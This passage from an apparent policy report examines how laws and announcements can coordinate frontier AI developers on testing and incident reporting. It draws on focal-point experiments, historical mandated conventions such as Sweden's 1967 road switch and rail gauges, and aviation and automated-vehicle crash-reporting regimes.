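The table below shows how confident a firm must be that its rival will follow the rule before it follows too. The fine applies to a firm that ignores the rule.

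| Game | No fine | Expected fine of 1 | Expected fine of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting incidents (pure coordination) | 1/2 | 1/4 | No confidence needed |
| Test method, for the firm that dislikes the rule (conflicting preferences) | 3/5 | 2/5 | No confidence needed |
| Thorough testing (assurance) | 3/4 | 1/2 | No confidence needed |
| Disclosure (prisoner's dilemma) | No confidence is enough | Both options pay the same | No confidence needed |

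A weak fine thus helps in the first three games but not with disclosure, where staying silent is still the better choice if the expected fine is below 1. Fines are also useful in pure coordination games, because payoffs vary from case to case. McAdams notes that drivers who normally keep to their side of the road will sometimes cross over to take a parking space. Similarly, a developer that normally benefits from a common way of counting incidents may be tempted to count differently after a month of unusually embarrassing incidents.

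### Do people follow a rule without a penalty?

When players want the same thing, a simple recommendation greatly improves coordination. McAdams reports an experiment in which pairs chose among three equally good options. They coordinated 40% of the time without advice and 98% when the experimenters recommended an option. In a game with four players, a signal from one randomly selected player raised coordination from 17.8% to 78.9%.

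In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2005), McAdams and Nadler looked for the same effect in a conflict. Each player chose to insist or to yield. If only one insisted, that player won $2 and the other got nothing. If both yielded, each won $1, and if both insisted, each lost $1. According to their 2003 working paper, 103 undergraduates took part. Eight acted as leaders, and the rest played about nine rounds, each time against a different anonymous opponent. In most groups, players received a recommendation before each round, from a spinner or a leader, about which of them should insist and which should yield. They were free to ignore it.

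| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Random leader | 74% |
| Leader with a top quiz score | 76% |

The 51% is the share of choices that would have matched by chance. The spinner raised that share by 14 points, even though it has no authority and cannot punish anyone. The quiz winners did significantly better than the spinner but no better than the random leaders. Players also rated opponents as fairer when they followed the message. Still, if players decided independently, a rate of 76% means both players followed the message in only about 58% of pairs.

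The 2008 experiments tested a legal rule directly. Participants imagined a dispute and decided whether to insist or give in. Some read that the law favoured the other side, but the scenarios ruled out any penalty for insisting. In the first experiment, 361 online volunteers imagined that they and a stranger claimed the same cat. In the second, 92 law students negotiated the remedy for a broken contract. Each dispute had one version in which the best choice depended on what the other person did and another in which insisting was always the best choice.

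| Dispute and game | Insisted without a rule | Insisted with a rule against them |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, coordination with conflict | 44% | 27% |
| Cat, prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% |
| Contract, coordination with conflict | 72% | 42% |
| Contract, prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% |

When each game was analyzed separately, the rule had a statistically significant effect only where players needed to coordinate, as the theory predicts. The contract dispute resembles Alder and Birch's disagreement over test methods, since each side preferred its own remedy but cared more about reaching a deal. The evidence is still thin. The difference between the two games was not itself significant in the cat experiment (*p* = 0.12). It was significant in the contract experiment, but that experiment had only about 23 students per version. No money depended on the answers in either experiment.

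Two older experiments, summarized in the 2003 working paper, bear on the assurance game. Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter added a 10% chance of a 200-cent penalty to one choice, then raised that choice's payoff by 20 cents to offset the average loss. Players still moved towards the choice that was best for everyone, although players who dislike risk might have done so to avoid the penalty. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld let groups of three vote on a fine too small to make selfishness unprofitable. Contributions to the group were three times higher when players had voted for the fine than when the experimenters imposed it or there was none. Players probably took a vote for the fine as a sign that the voter meant to contribute. A developer's public support for a testing law could be a similar sign, but developers can also support a law for the publicity and then comply with as little of it as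 possible.

Scholars disagree about how much conflict a focal point can survive. McAdams and Nadler reason that a person will take $99 for matching on an obvious answer rather than hold out for $100 on a less obvious one. But Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, concluded that even a minute difference in payoffs may cause large failures of coordination, possibly because each player starts to wonder whether the other will hold out for the extra dollar.

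An explicit recommendation may be more reliable than an option that stands out, since the spinner worked even though one player got $2 and the other nothing. But a recommendation can fail when a fairer option is available. McAdams describes a game in which players could split 10 points equally or 7 to 3. When an arbiter kept recommending the same unequal split, more than half of the players stuck with the equal one. When the arbiter alternated which side got 7, all of them eventually followed the recommendation. A government could similarly divide the advantage by adopting Alder's test method and Birch's definition of an incident.

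### From students to a handful of large companies

Frontier developers differ from the students in these experiments, who were strangers, chose simultaneously, could not talk, and could not change their payoffs. Leading developers know one another, talk through the Frontier Model Forum, watch what rivals do before they act, and have lawyers to find the gaps in a rule. Companies that can talk need less help with pure coordination, so an announcement may add less than it did in the experiments.

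Lobbying could also weaken an announcement. Students could not change the spinner's choice, but companies can try to change a rule before and after it passes, and opponents of New York's requirement for outside evaluators succeeded. If Birch expects to win a change next year, it has less reason to rebuild its tests around this year's rule, and Alder has less reason to expect Birch to do so.

The closest real-world parallel in this research involves states, which are also few, powerful and used to dealing with one another. McAdams and Nadler cite Tom Ginsburg and McAdams's study of the International Court of Justice, which has no police to enforce its judgments. States complied most often in disputes where they needed to coordinate. That fits the theory, but governments may also care about the court's legitimacy. McAdams and Nadler acknowledge that, outside a laboratory, a law's prominence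 is hard to separate from its legitimacy and penalties.

The law professor Eric Posner makes a broader criticism in *Richard McAdams’ The Expressive Powers of Law*. Game theory, he writes, is good at showing that cooperation is consistent with rational behaviour, but less good at showing that rational people must cooperate. Anyone who sees developers follow a rule can say afterwards that they were playing a coordination game. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to identify the game before the rule takes effect.

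### When does a rule become focal?

McAdams and Nadler expect a law to coordinate behaviour if it is public and clear, and if no other strong cue points people to different behaviour. Basu adds that people must expect others, including officials, to act on the law.

With so few companies, publicity is the easiest condition to meet, but each company must also know that the others have received the same message. Officials would not achieve this by giving every developer the same advice in separate private meetings. The classified federal test for cyber-attack skills could coordinate participating developers if each knows that its rivals face the same procedure, but it cannot guide developers that don't take part.

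A rule must also be precise enough for every company to read it the same way, such as "Run ten attempts at each task." The EU's call for standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art is too vague, because Alder and Birch could each claim that its own method qualifies. The White House demand for reports of "incidents involving their models" is also too vague.

Even a rule that everyone has heard can fail to coordinate people if other messages compete with it. McAdams imagines a country choosing among three systems of measurement, each with many supporters. One more endorsement changes little unless its source stands out, as a government usually does. The strongest competitor is often existing practice. If everyone already drives on the right, McAdams notes, an unenforced order to keep left will probably fail. A government that wants developers to drop a test they all use will therefore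 need more than an announcement. But it could settle the meaning of an undefined term, such as the "end date" of an incident, just by publishing a definition.

The last condition is that companies expect their rivals to comply. A credible fine and a record of compliance with past announcements both help. If developers ignored the federal demand for immediate reports without consequence, they would have less reason to expect their rivals to follow the next demand.

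### Could so few companies simply agree?

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so they probably don't need a law to agree on the layout of a form. When their preferences conflict, talks can end in deadlock, but a standards body or an arbitrator they all trust could break the deadlock as well as a government could.

Firms may also promise to test thoroughly without meaning to. In the assurance game above, a firm that tests thinly gets 3 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by lying about its plans. Suppose the rival's thorough testing delays its release, which brings the firm that tests thinly extra customers and raises its payoff to 3.5. That firm would then promise thorough testing whatever it planned to do, and its rival would need to be 86% confident in the promise, up from 75%, to test thoroughly itself. A fine for thin testing lowers the confidence needed, and official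 checks would show who kept the promise. A private agreement to disclose works only if the firms can detect and punish a breach themselves, and it doesn't bind companies that never joined it, including new ones.

Some of these agreements are risky because US and EU competition law prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrict competition. Companies can usually set technical standards together if the process is open and they don't use it to fix prices or output, so a common incident form or scoring rule should raise few problems. A pact among the leading developers to hold back their models until all had passed a test would be riskier, because it would limit what they sell, and a court might not accept safety as a justification. Sharing unpublished launch dates to make the pact work would add to the risk.

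The legal risk is therefore greatest for delays and thresholds, where developers most need assurance about one another. A statute can avoid much of this risk because each company is then obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. US law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for legislation, so developers could openly ask for a common threshold that they might not dare to agree on in private. But they could also ask for a threshold that none of their models will reach.

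## What happened when governments ordered a change of convention?

Governments have ordered people to drive on the other side of the road, build railways to a different width and sell food in different units. Some orders changed behaviour overnight, while others left the old practice in place for decades. The most complete changes came after long preparation, with everybody switching on a set date. Heavy penalties were less effective than one might expect when the law had wide exceptions or people had strong private reasons to keep the old practice.

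Five cases test the theory of focal points and fines under less controlled conditions than a laboratory experiment. In each, it matters whether people gained by following the same convention as others, who paid for the switch, whether it happened on one date, whether everyone could see who had switched, and how much of the old practice survived.

### Sweden moves to the right

Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, but more than 90% of drivers had cars built for driving on the right, with the steering wheel on the left. They sat next to the kerb and had a poor view of oncoming traffic when they overtook. Drivers in Norway and Finland kept right, and about five million vehicles a year crossed the borders.

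In a non-binding referendum in October 1955, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left and less than 16% chose to switch to the right. That made sense for anyone who rarely drove abroad, because Swedish drivers already kept to the same side and a switch would bring them mainly expense and danger. Parliament nevertheless approved the change in 1963, under pressure from the Council of Europe and the Nordic Council, and allowed four years to prepare.

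Sweden changed the side of the road it drove on at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, after all traffic had stopped. A team of psychologists had helped design the publicity campaigns, according to *H Day*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Today I Found Out's *That Time Sweden Changed Its Traffic Direction in a Single Day* (2016) describes how workers put up new traffic lights in advance and wrapped them in black plastic to avoid confusing drivers. Buses had their doors on the wrong side for the new traffic. *When Sweden switched driving lanes*, a blog post by the Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, counts more than 1,000 new buses and 8,000 older ones that needed doors on both sides.

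The state paid most of the cost. Estimates of the total are rough. Today I Found Out puts it at about £40 million in 1967 money, and *H Day* puts it at the equivalent of about $250 million.

The table below shows what happened to road safety. The Monday accident figures come from The Daily Omnivore's *Dagen H* (2011), the insurance figures from the Adam Smith Institute and the deaths from Popular Science.

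| Measure | Before | At the switch | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents reported on a Monday | 130 to 198 | 125 on the first Monday | Accident rate back to its old level within two years |
| Motor insurance claims | Usual level | Down 40% | Accidents back to their previous level within six weeks |
| Road deaths in a year | 1,313 in 1965 | 1,077 in 1967 | Rose again, but fell relative to the number of cars |

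These figures show that a country could reverse a lifelong habit in one morning without a surge in crashes. Deaths were 18% lower in 1967 than in 1965, but that doesn't show that driving on the right was safer. Swedes drove on the left for the first eight months of 1967, drivers were unusually careful for a while, and the government had lowered speed limits by 10 km/h.

Sweden's switch to driving on the right worked even though most voters had opposed it. Once everyone else was on the right, a driver who kept left risked a head-on collision, and all drivers could see which side the others were using. Popular Science reports that 57% of Swedes viewed the change favourably afterwards.

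McAdams argues that an unenforced order to switch sides of the road would probably fail. Sweden's switch does not contradict this, because the government changed the signs, lights and buses as well as the rule. It also made sure everyone knew the minute when other drivers would switch.

### Two ways to remove a break of gauge

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. Ordinary trains cannot run from one gauge onto another, so workers have to move the freight to another train or change the wheels under every wagon.

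In Britain the Great Western Railway used a gauge of about seven feet, while most other companies used 4 feet 8½ inches. Parliament chose the narrower gauge, and the *Railway Regulation (Gauge) Act, 1846* (Irish Statute Book) made it illegal to build a passenger railway in Great Britain on any other gauge. A company that did so had to pay £10 per mile for each day it broke the law, and the authorities could also tear up the track.

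However, the penalty applied to very few of the broad-gauge lines. Companies could keep and repair the ones they had already built, and the law set no date for converting them. Parliament could also name a different gauge in the special act that a company normally needed to build a line. Read literally, one clause even prohibited altering the gauge of an existing passenger railway, so a company would have needed further legislation to convert to the standard gauge.

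According to Railfanning.org's *Railway Regulation (Gauge) Act*, the law confined broad gauge to the south-west of England and Wales and so led to its decline. But the last broad-gauge trains ran in May 1892, almost 46 years after the act. Parliament had spared the Great Western the cost of an immediate switch, but this left passengers and traders facing delays wherever the gauges met. On some lines the company laid a third rail so that both kinds of train could run, which made the mix of gauges easier to manage.

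Railways in the southern United States changed gauge much faster without a law. In the early 1880s most of their track had a five-foot gauge, while in other regions at least 95% of track was generally standard gauge or compatible with it. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The share of southern track that standard trains could use rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

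*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) explains that the railways that did this belonged to a cartel. The Southern Railway & Steamship Association had fixed freight prices for most of the region's large carriers since 1875. In July 1885 its members decided to convert, and in February 1886 they committed to the plan.

No southern railway had much reason to convert alone. A company on the edge of the region would only have moved the break in gauge to the other end of its own line, and one in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours. The cartel let the railways agree on a date. By holding prices up, it also let them keep the savings from conversion and recover the cost of the work. The agreement was private, but the cartel put pressure on railways to join by denying connecting traffic to those that refused.

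Gross puts the total cost at at least about $1.2 million at the time. One company spent roughly 1.6 times as much on converting as the breaks in gauge had directly cost it each year, so it recovered the money in under 20 months if converting removed all of that cost.

Gross measured the effect on trade using the cartel's records for 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities. Steamships make a useful comparison because their cargo avoided the break in gauge. Stopping at the break raised the cost of a short journey by a larger proportion than that of a long one, so the effect should have been greatest on short routes, and it was. The railways' share of traffic rose from 40% to 56% on the shorter routes, while on the longer ones it went from 23% to 19%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

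But total shipments grew no faster on the shorter routes, and the cartel did not cut its prices. The common gauge moved business from ships to railways, and the railways kept the savings. Firms can therefore solve a coordination problem among themselves without passing much of the benefit on to customers. Gross argues that the conversion might not have happened at that time or scale without the cartel or mergers. Railways in other regions had already moved to the standard gauge, however, and two lines linking the South to the Midwest had done so in 1881 and 1885.

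The southern railways had an easier change to make than the Great Western, so their example doesn't by itself show that private agreement works better than legislation. They had to move a rail by three inches, while the Great Western had to narrow its track by more than two feet and rebuild or replace its trains. Britain's law was also mainly meant to stop the problem from growing. A law that covers only new construction can do that cheaply, but it leaves the old practice in place until the owners choose to give it up.

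### Metric units with and without a timetable

Australia used British imperial units until the 1970s. Parliament passed a Metric Conversion Act in 1970, and a new board planned the change industry by industry over about ten years. Weather forecasters moved to Celsius in September 1972. Road authorities replaced distance and speed signs across the country in July 1974. By the late 1970s packaged goods carried metric labels. The government closed the board in 1981, by which time imperial units had lost most of their role in trade. Many Australians still give their height in feet and inches, and pilots still measure altitude in feet.

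The board did not need a single date for the whole country, because only businesses that dealt with one another had to switch together. A builder has to use the same units as a timber merchant, for example, but not as a racecourse. Businesses generally paid their own costs, which gave them a reason to convert when their equipment needed replacing anyway, if the timetable allowed it. Laws on weights and measures then withdrew imperial units from most trade, so shops could not keep the old system indefinitely.

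The United States passed the Metric Conversion Act in December 1975. The act made conversion voluntary, set no deadline, and created a board that could encourage industries to plan for the switch but could not require them to make it. When the federal highway agency proposed metric road signs in 1977, the public objected and the agency dropped the plan. The board closed in 1982, when most Americans still used miles, pounds and gallons.

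Some American firms did convert. Carmakers and other manufacturers that sold or produced abroad moved to metric parts because their foreign plants and suppliers used them, so they benefited whatever other Americans did. Wine and spirits makers converted because federal rules required metric bottle sizes, from 1979 for wine and 1980 for spirits. That requirement, which covered one industry and set a deadline, succeeded in the same country and decade in which a general invitation to convert mostly failed.

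The contrast with Australia still doesn't show how much the law contributed. Australian firms had more to gain from converting because Britain, New Zealand and other trading partners were converting at about the same time. American firms had a huge home market that already shared one set of units. A compulsory American timetable would have met much stronger resistance, and Congress might have repealed it.

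Units of measurement can also coexist more easily than left-hand and right-hand driving. A manufacturer can print grams and ounces on the same packet, and an engineer can convert one to the other exactly. This makes a change safer, since nobody has to guess what a label means. But it reduces the pressure to finish the change, because people who prefer the old units can keep using them with little trouble.

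### A law that followed the clocks

American towns once set their clocks by the sun, so noon came a few minutes later in each town to the west. Railways needed a common clock for their timetables, but by the early 1880s they were using about 50 different times. On 18 November 1883 the railways of the United States and Canada adopted a few time zones set an hour apart, without an order from Congress.

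The change was easy to copy because resetting a clock cost almost nothing. Most large cities soon set their public clocks to railway time, since a resident who went by the sun would miss trains. The railway companies gained most from a common time, and they also ran the stations where people checked it.

Congress did not make the time zones law until 1918, 35 years after the railways adopted them. The Standard Time Act gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, the power to set the zones' boundaries. By then most of the country already followed the zones, though Detroit had kept its own local time until the early twentieth century. The law could still settle disputes. Courts had had to decide, for example, whether a contract that expired at noon meant noon by the sun or by the railway.

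The same act also introduced daylight saving time, which was not an established convention. Farmers objected, and in 1919 Congress repealed that part over President Wilson's veto. The time zones survived, but daylight saving lasted two summers as a national rule. States and cities then made their own choices until a federal law in 1966 set common dates for those that used it. People did change their clocks, but some disliked the practice enough to have the law repealed, which is also a risk for a rule that a few large companies dislike.

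### Footbinding and the limits of an edict

Footbinding in China is the hardest case to interpret, because scholars disagree about why families did it and why they stopped. Mothers usually began binding a daughter's feet when she was about five to eight, bending the smaller toes under each foot and wrapping it tightly. This caused years of pain and left many women unable to walk far, so daughters suffered most from a practice their families chose.

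China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, and issued another edict in 1847. Both attempts failed, according to *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996), which explains footbinding as a convention of the marriage market. Parents believed a daughter needed bound feet to make a proper marriage, so even those who opposed the practice followed it. A family that stopped alone would have harmed its daughter's prospects without changing anyone else's behaviour.

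Reformers offered families a way to give up foot-binding together. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons mattered because it gave the members' daughters potential husbands. Chinese reformers later used the same method, and one society, which set up its headquarters in Shanghai in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members.

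Mackie uses a diagram from Schelling to show how a minority could change the whole market. As an invented example, let *n* be the number of other families in a district that have given up binding. Suppose natural feet are worth −3 + 0.1*n* to a family and bound feet are worth 0.02*n*.

- If everyone binds, *n* is 0. Binding is worth 0 and natural feet −3, so nobody stops alone.
- Once about 30 other families have stopped, natural feet are worth 0. A pledge group of that size does as well as it did when everyone bound.
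- Outsiders still prefer binding, which is now worth 0.6. They will follow only when *n* passes 37.5, where the two choices are worth the same.
- If a publicity campaign then lowers the value of binding by 1 and raises that of natural feet by 1, the tipping point falls to 12.5. The 30 families that have already pledged exceed it, and everyone else gains by joining them.

When 30 to 37 families had pledged, a member could still gain by secretly breaking its promise. Making the pledge public helped, because breaking it would damage the family's honour.

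The timing fits this account. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the rate of footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. Mackie argues that general modernization was too slow to explain such a sudden end. The new republican government banned the practice in 1912, and the ban succeeded in many places. By then, however, leading Chinese opinion had already turned against footbinding.

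Later researchers doubt that either the pledges or the bans ended footbinding in the countryside. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates argue from interviews with 1,800 elderly women that binding kept young girls sitting still at spinning, weaving and other handwork that their families sold. On this view, footbinding died out when factory goods made the work worthless, and families didn't need to coordinate because each one lost its own reason to bind.

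*Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) tested the economic account with surveys of more than 7,600 women, nearly all from rural inland areas. Girls who made goods for sale were 1.24 times as likely as other girls to have had bound feet in one dataset, and 1.05 times as likely in the other. The first result weakened in a further statistical check. Whether a woman had heard of a ban as a girl did not predict whether her family had bound her feet (*p* = 0.957). This measure is indirect, because parents made the decision and may have known of a ban when their daughter did not.

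The surveys also recorded that many women took off their bindings to avoid a fine and put them back on when the danger had passed. An inspector who counted bound feet on the day of a visit would have overestimated the effect of the ban.

Mackie had seen some of Gates's work before his article appeared. Gates's respondents almost never recalled hearing the reformers' message. Mackie replied that the societies could have influenced villages indirectly, through the example of the elite, and that an economic motive could exist alongside a marriage convention. The two accounts are partly compatible, but Mackie and Gates attribute very different amounts of the change to the pledges.

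In Taiwan, the Japanese colonial government first worked with local elites to campaign against foot-binding. The campaigns discouraged parents from binding young girls' feet but persuaded few adult women to unbind theirs, which was painful. The government banned foot-binding in 1915, and *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú* (Taiwan Insight, 2024) reports that officials then forced about 63% of women with bound feet to unbind them. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) reports that the share of adult women with bound feet fell from around 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920.

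The rapid expansion of sugarcane farming between 1905 and 1915 also reduced foot-binding, because the farms needed women who could work in the fields. Cheng and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in a township's cane cultivation raised the share of women who unbound their feet by 18.9 percentage points. To isolate the effect of cane cultivation, they used the routes of railways that carried only cane. Because the ban covered the whole island, it cannot by itself explain why cane districts changed more, although it could explain part of the overall decline.

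Marriage seems to have mattered too. The Hakka, one of Taiwan's two largest ethnic groups, did not bind feet, and they often married into the larger Hoklo group, which did. Cheng and colleagues found less binding among Hoklo women in districts with more Hakka residents, as one would expect if some families bound their daughters' feet to attract husbands. But Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips cite earlier research in which binding made no significant difference to most rural women's marriages.

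The safest conclusion is that edicts failed when families still had a reason to disobey and officials could not watch them. The 1912 and Taiwanese bans did better after other people and forces had weakened families' reason to disobey. It is uncertain how much the pledge societies contributed, especially outside the cities.

### The cases compared

Gauge and metric units each include two different attempts, so the table has seven rows for the five cases.

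| Change | Gain from matching | Who paid | Single date | Could others see who had switched? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's driving side, 1967 | Very large, since a mismatch could kill | Mostly the state | Yes | Yes, at once | Nothing |
| Britain's railway gauge, 1846 | Large for traffic between networks | Passengers and traders at each break, later the Great Western | No | Yes | Broad gauge for almost 46 years |
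| Southern US railway gauge, 1886 | Large if neighbouring lines also converted | The railways, which kept the savings | Yes, over two days | Yes | Other gauges on about 8% of track in 1887 |
| Australia's metric units, from 1970 | Moderate, and larger as trading partners converted | Mostly businesses | One for each industry | Yes, on signs and labels | Some everyday speech and aviation |
| US metric units, from 1975 | Large for firms that worked abroad, small for others | Firms that chose to convert | No | Yes | Customary units in most daily life |
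| US standard time, 1883 and 1918 | Large for railways and their passengers | Almost no cost | Yes, for the railways | Yes, on public clocks | Local time in a few cities for some years |
| Footbinding in China | Disputed | Families, and women who unbound their feet | No | Only partly, since women could rebind | Binding in some rural areas until the mid-twentieth century |

Changes with a common date are fast and nearly complete, whether a parliament, a cartel or a group of railways set the date. But people may set dates mainly when they already expect a change to succeed. Sweden's government could set a date in 1967 because it had four years and the money to prepare. A Chinese emperor could also have set a date, but families would still have had no reason to obey.

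How long an old convention lasted also depended on how easily it could coexist with the new one. Drivers on the same road cannot follow different rules about which side to use, even for an hour. A country can keep two rail gauges if someone pays for the transfers between them, and printing two sets of units on a label costs almost nothing. This suggests that a government should set an end date for a transitional arrangement in advance, because the arrangement removes much of the reason to finish the change.

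These cases are weak evidence for how often mandates work. They are a small, deliberately chosen group. Any list like this one probably contains too many successes, because people commemorate successful changes, while an order that everyone ignored may leave little record. Several changes also coincided with economic shifts that pushed in the same direction, and no one can observe what would have happened in these countries without the law.

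### Applying the cases to AI

Changing a reporting format is like changing the side of the road people drive on in some useful ways. Developers lose little by putting the same facts in a different order, and most have no established reporting system to replace. A government can name a day after which every new report must use its form. It could also pay part of the cost of switching, as Sweden did, in this case by supplying software and worked examples. The authority can see immediately whether a report follows the form, but rival developers can't if reports are confidential, so the authority would have to publish which companies had switched.

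This applies only to the format. A developer that wants to hide an incident is more like a family with its own reason to keep binding feet, and an inspection on a known date would not show what the developer does the rest of the year.

A test method is much less like a driving side, because some developers may not want to use the same one as others, and all of them would lose the ability to compare new models with their earlier ones. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell who had really switched, since published settings don't show how hard a company tried to bring out a model's abilities. Governments could still set a date for switching, for instance by applying the new method to every model released after it. If developers ran both the old and the new tests for a period, they would preserve some comparisons, much as a third rail let trains of both gauges use one line.

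The greatest difference is how long the standard stays useful. Engineers still build railways to the gauge that Parliament chose in 1846. OpenAI's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose about eightfold on the same harness between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which came out months apart. Tests that become too easy this quickly need to be replaced often, and developers would have to pay to switch each time.

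## What happened when other industries were given a common test or report by law?

When a law makes a company file a report or pass a test, outsiders usually see only the resulting document, and the company can sometimes satisfy the law without revealing much. Lawmakers have run into this problem in aviation, automated driving, accounting, car emissions and banking. They obtained uniform documents in all five, but the figures in those documents became comparable mainly where someone outside the company could check them and where being candid did not hurt the company too much.

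### Aviation: more reports, uneven analysis

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares anything. The FAA also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and had not been found in violation during the previous five years. Crimes and accidents are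 excluded.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, probably in large part because pilots who report a mistake get some protection from punishment. Growth in air traffic and online filing also raised the numbers. NASA warns against treating the reports as rates, because nobody knows what share of events people report. A jump in reports of near-collisions may mean that near-collisions increased or that pilots reported more of them. Whether a regulator or another agency runs the system is one of the design choices that Wei and Heim examine.

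Europe made reporting compulsory. A 2003 EU directive required member states to collect reports, but they implemented it so differently that Europe ended up with several databases. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) replaced the directive in November 2015 and is still in force. Pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others must report listed events within 72 hours to their employer, who then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. Everyone uses a taxonomy based on that of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the world's accident-reporting rules. The employer normally has 30 days for a preliminary analysis and three months for a final one, and national authorities send all reports to a central European database.

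The regulation also requires a "just culture", which means employers may not punish people for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but may still punish gross negligence and deliberate violations.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) counts just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, an increase of about 45%. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from protecting reporters, because the regulation extended the reporting duty to companies at the same time, and 11 member states had failed to appoint a body to enforce the protection. In small companies, colleagues could often work out who had filed an anonymous report from the circumstances it described.

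Several practices remained inconsistent despite the shared taxonomy. Most member states stored compulsory and voluntary reports together, so the European Commission could not tell how well companies were meeting their legal duty. Some companies had no formal check on the quality of their reports, and national authorities analysed them in different depth. A common scheme for rating the risk of each event was still incomplete in 2020, and national authorities did not have to use it until January 2023.

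Some authorities blamed the amount of detail they had to process, because entering and storing it left staff little time to analyse it. Requiring more fields can therefore reduce what an authority learns if it has a fixed number of staff.

After the regulation, the accident rate fell from 3.5 per million flights to 1.3, while a statistical projection suggested that it would otherwise have stayed flat. The Commission, which was reviewing its own policy, still concluded that it could not separate the effect of reporting from that of the rest of the aviation safety system. It claimed only that the regulation had probably contributed.

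### Automated vehicles: counts that depend on detection

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Until then the agency had received few timely crash notices, and the notices varied between manufacturers.

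The order covers fully automated systems, such as those in driverless taxis, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. A company must report a Level 2 crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. All companies use the same form.

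Manufacturers do not all learn about the same share of crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars transmit crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately. Other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. A company's duty to report begins when it receives notice of the crash. It must send NHTSA any new information it receives, but it does not have to seek that information out.

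NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, shows why crash counts are hard to compare across companies. Tesla had reported 273 of the 392 crashes involving Level 2 driver-assistance systems. Its cars send data wirelessly, which may help it learn of more crashes, but many Teslas were also on the road and their drivers may have used the system more. The data could not separate these factors, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel.

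Mileage alone would not solve the problem. If two carmakers each had 100 reportable crashes, but the first's cars travelled 1 billion miles with the system on and the second's travelled 500 million, the second would have twice the crash rate.

| | First carmaker | Second carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that happened | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes the company detected and reported | 90 | 30 |
| Miles with the system on | 1 billion | 500 million |
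| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Judged by reported crashes alone, the first carmaker looks three times as dangerous as the second. Dividing by mileage narrows the gap but still ranks the two in the wrong order. The first carmaker could also improve its published record by collecting less data, when a safety regulator wants it to collect more.

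NHTSA has amended the order several times. Walters and Watkins (2023) describe the second amendment, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules.

| In force from | Main rules or changes |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | Crash reports within 24 hours |
| May 2023 | Five days for less serious crashes; a new definition of when a system is "engaged"; clearer rules on what counts as notice of a crash |
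| June 2025 | Five days for the most severe crashes and monthly reports for the rest; a minimum level of property damage for less severe crashes of fully automated vehicles; normally one report per crash, even if several companies were involved |

The 2025 changes reduced paperwork and double counting. They also made the data less consistent over time, and NHTSA now keeps data from before June 2025 in a separate archive. None of the amendments requires a minimum ability to detect crashes.

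Companies sometimes classified a Level 2 system as fully automated, or the reverse, which puts a crash in the wrong group. They can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the system's version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders would need those fields to work out why the crash happened.

The order is more useful for NHTSA's investigations of possible defects than for comparing carmakers. To open an investigation, the agency needs prompt notice of a serious crash, but it doesn't need to know whether another carmaker would have detected a similar one.

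Since 2014 California's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test automated cars to record each "disengagement", when the system fails or safety requires the test driver to take over, and to report these every year with the miles driven. For 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200.

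Baidu's lead over Waymo could easily have been luck. If disengagements occur independently at a steady rate, Baidu's six are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from one every 8,000 miles to one every 49,000, at 95% confidence. Waymo's rate falls well within that range.

Companies also had to decide for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. A cautious driver who takes over early adds a takeover to the count that might have been avoided by waiting. A company could improve its figure by driving on quiet roads, but it would learn less. Waymo and its rival Cruise publicly criticized the measure in early 2020. In 2025 the department proposed replacing the annual disengagement report with more specific reports of system failures.

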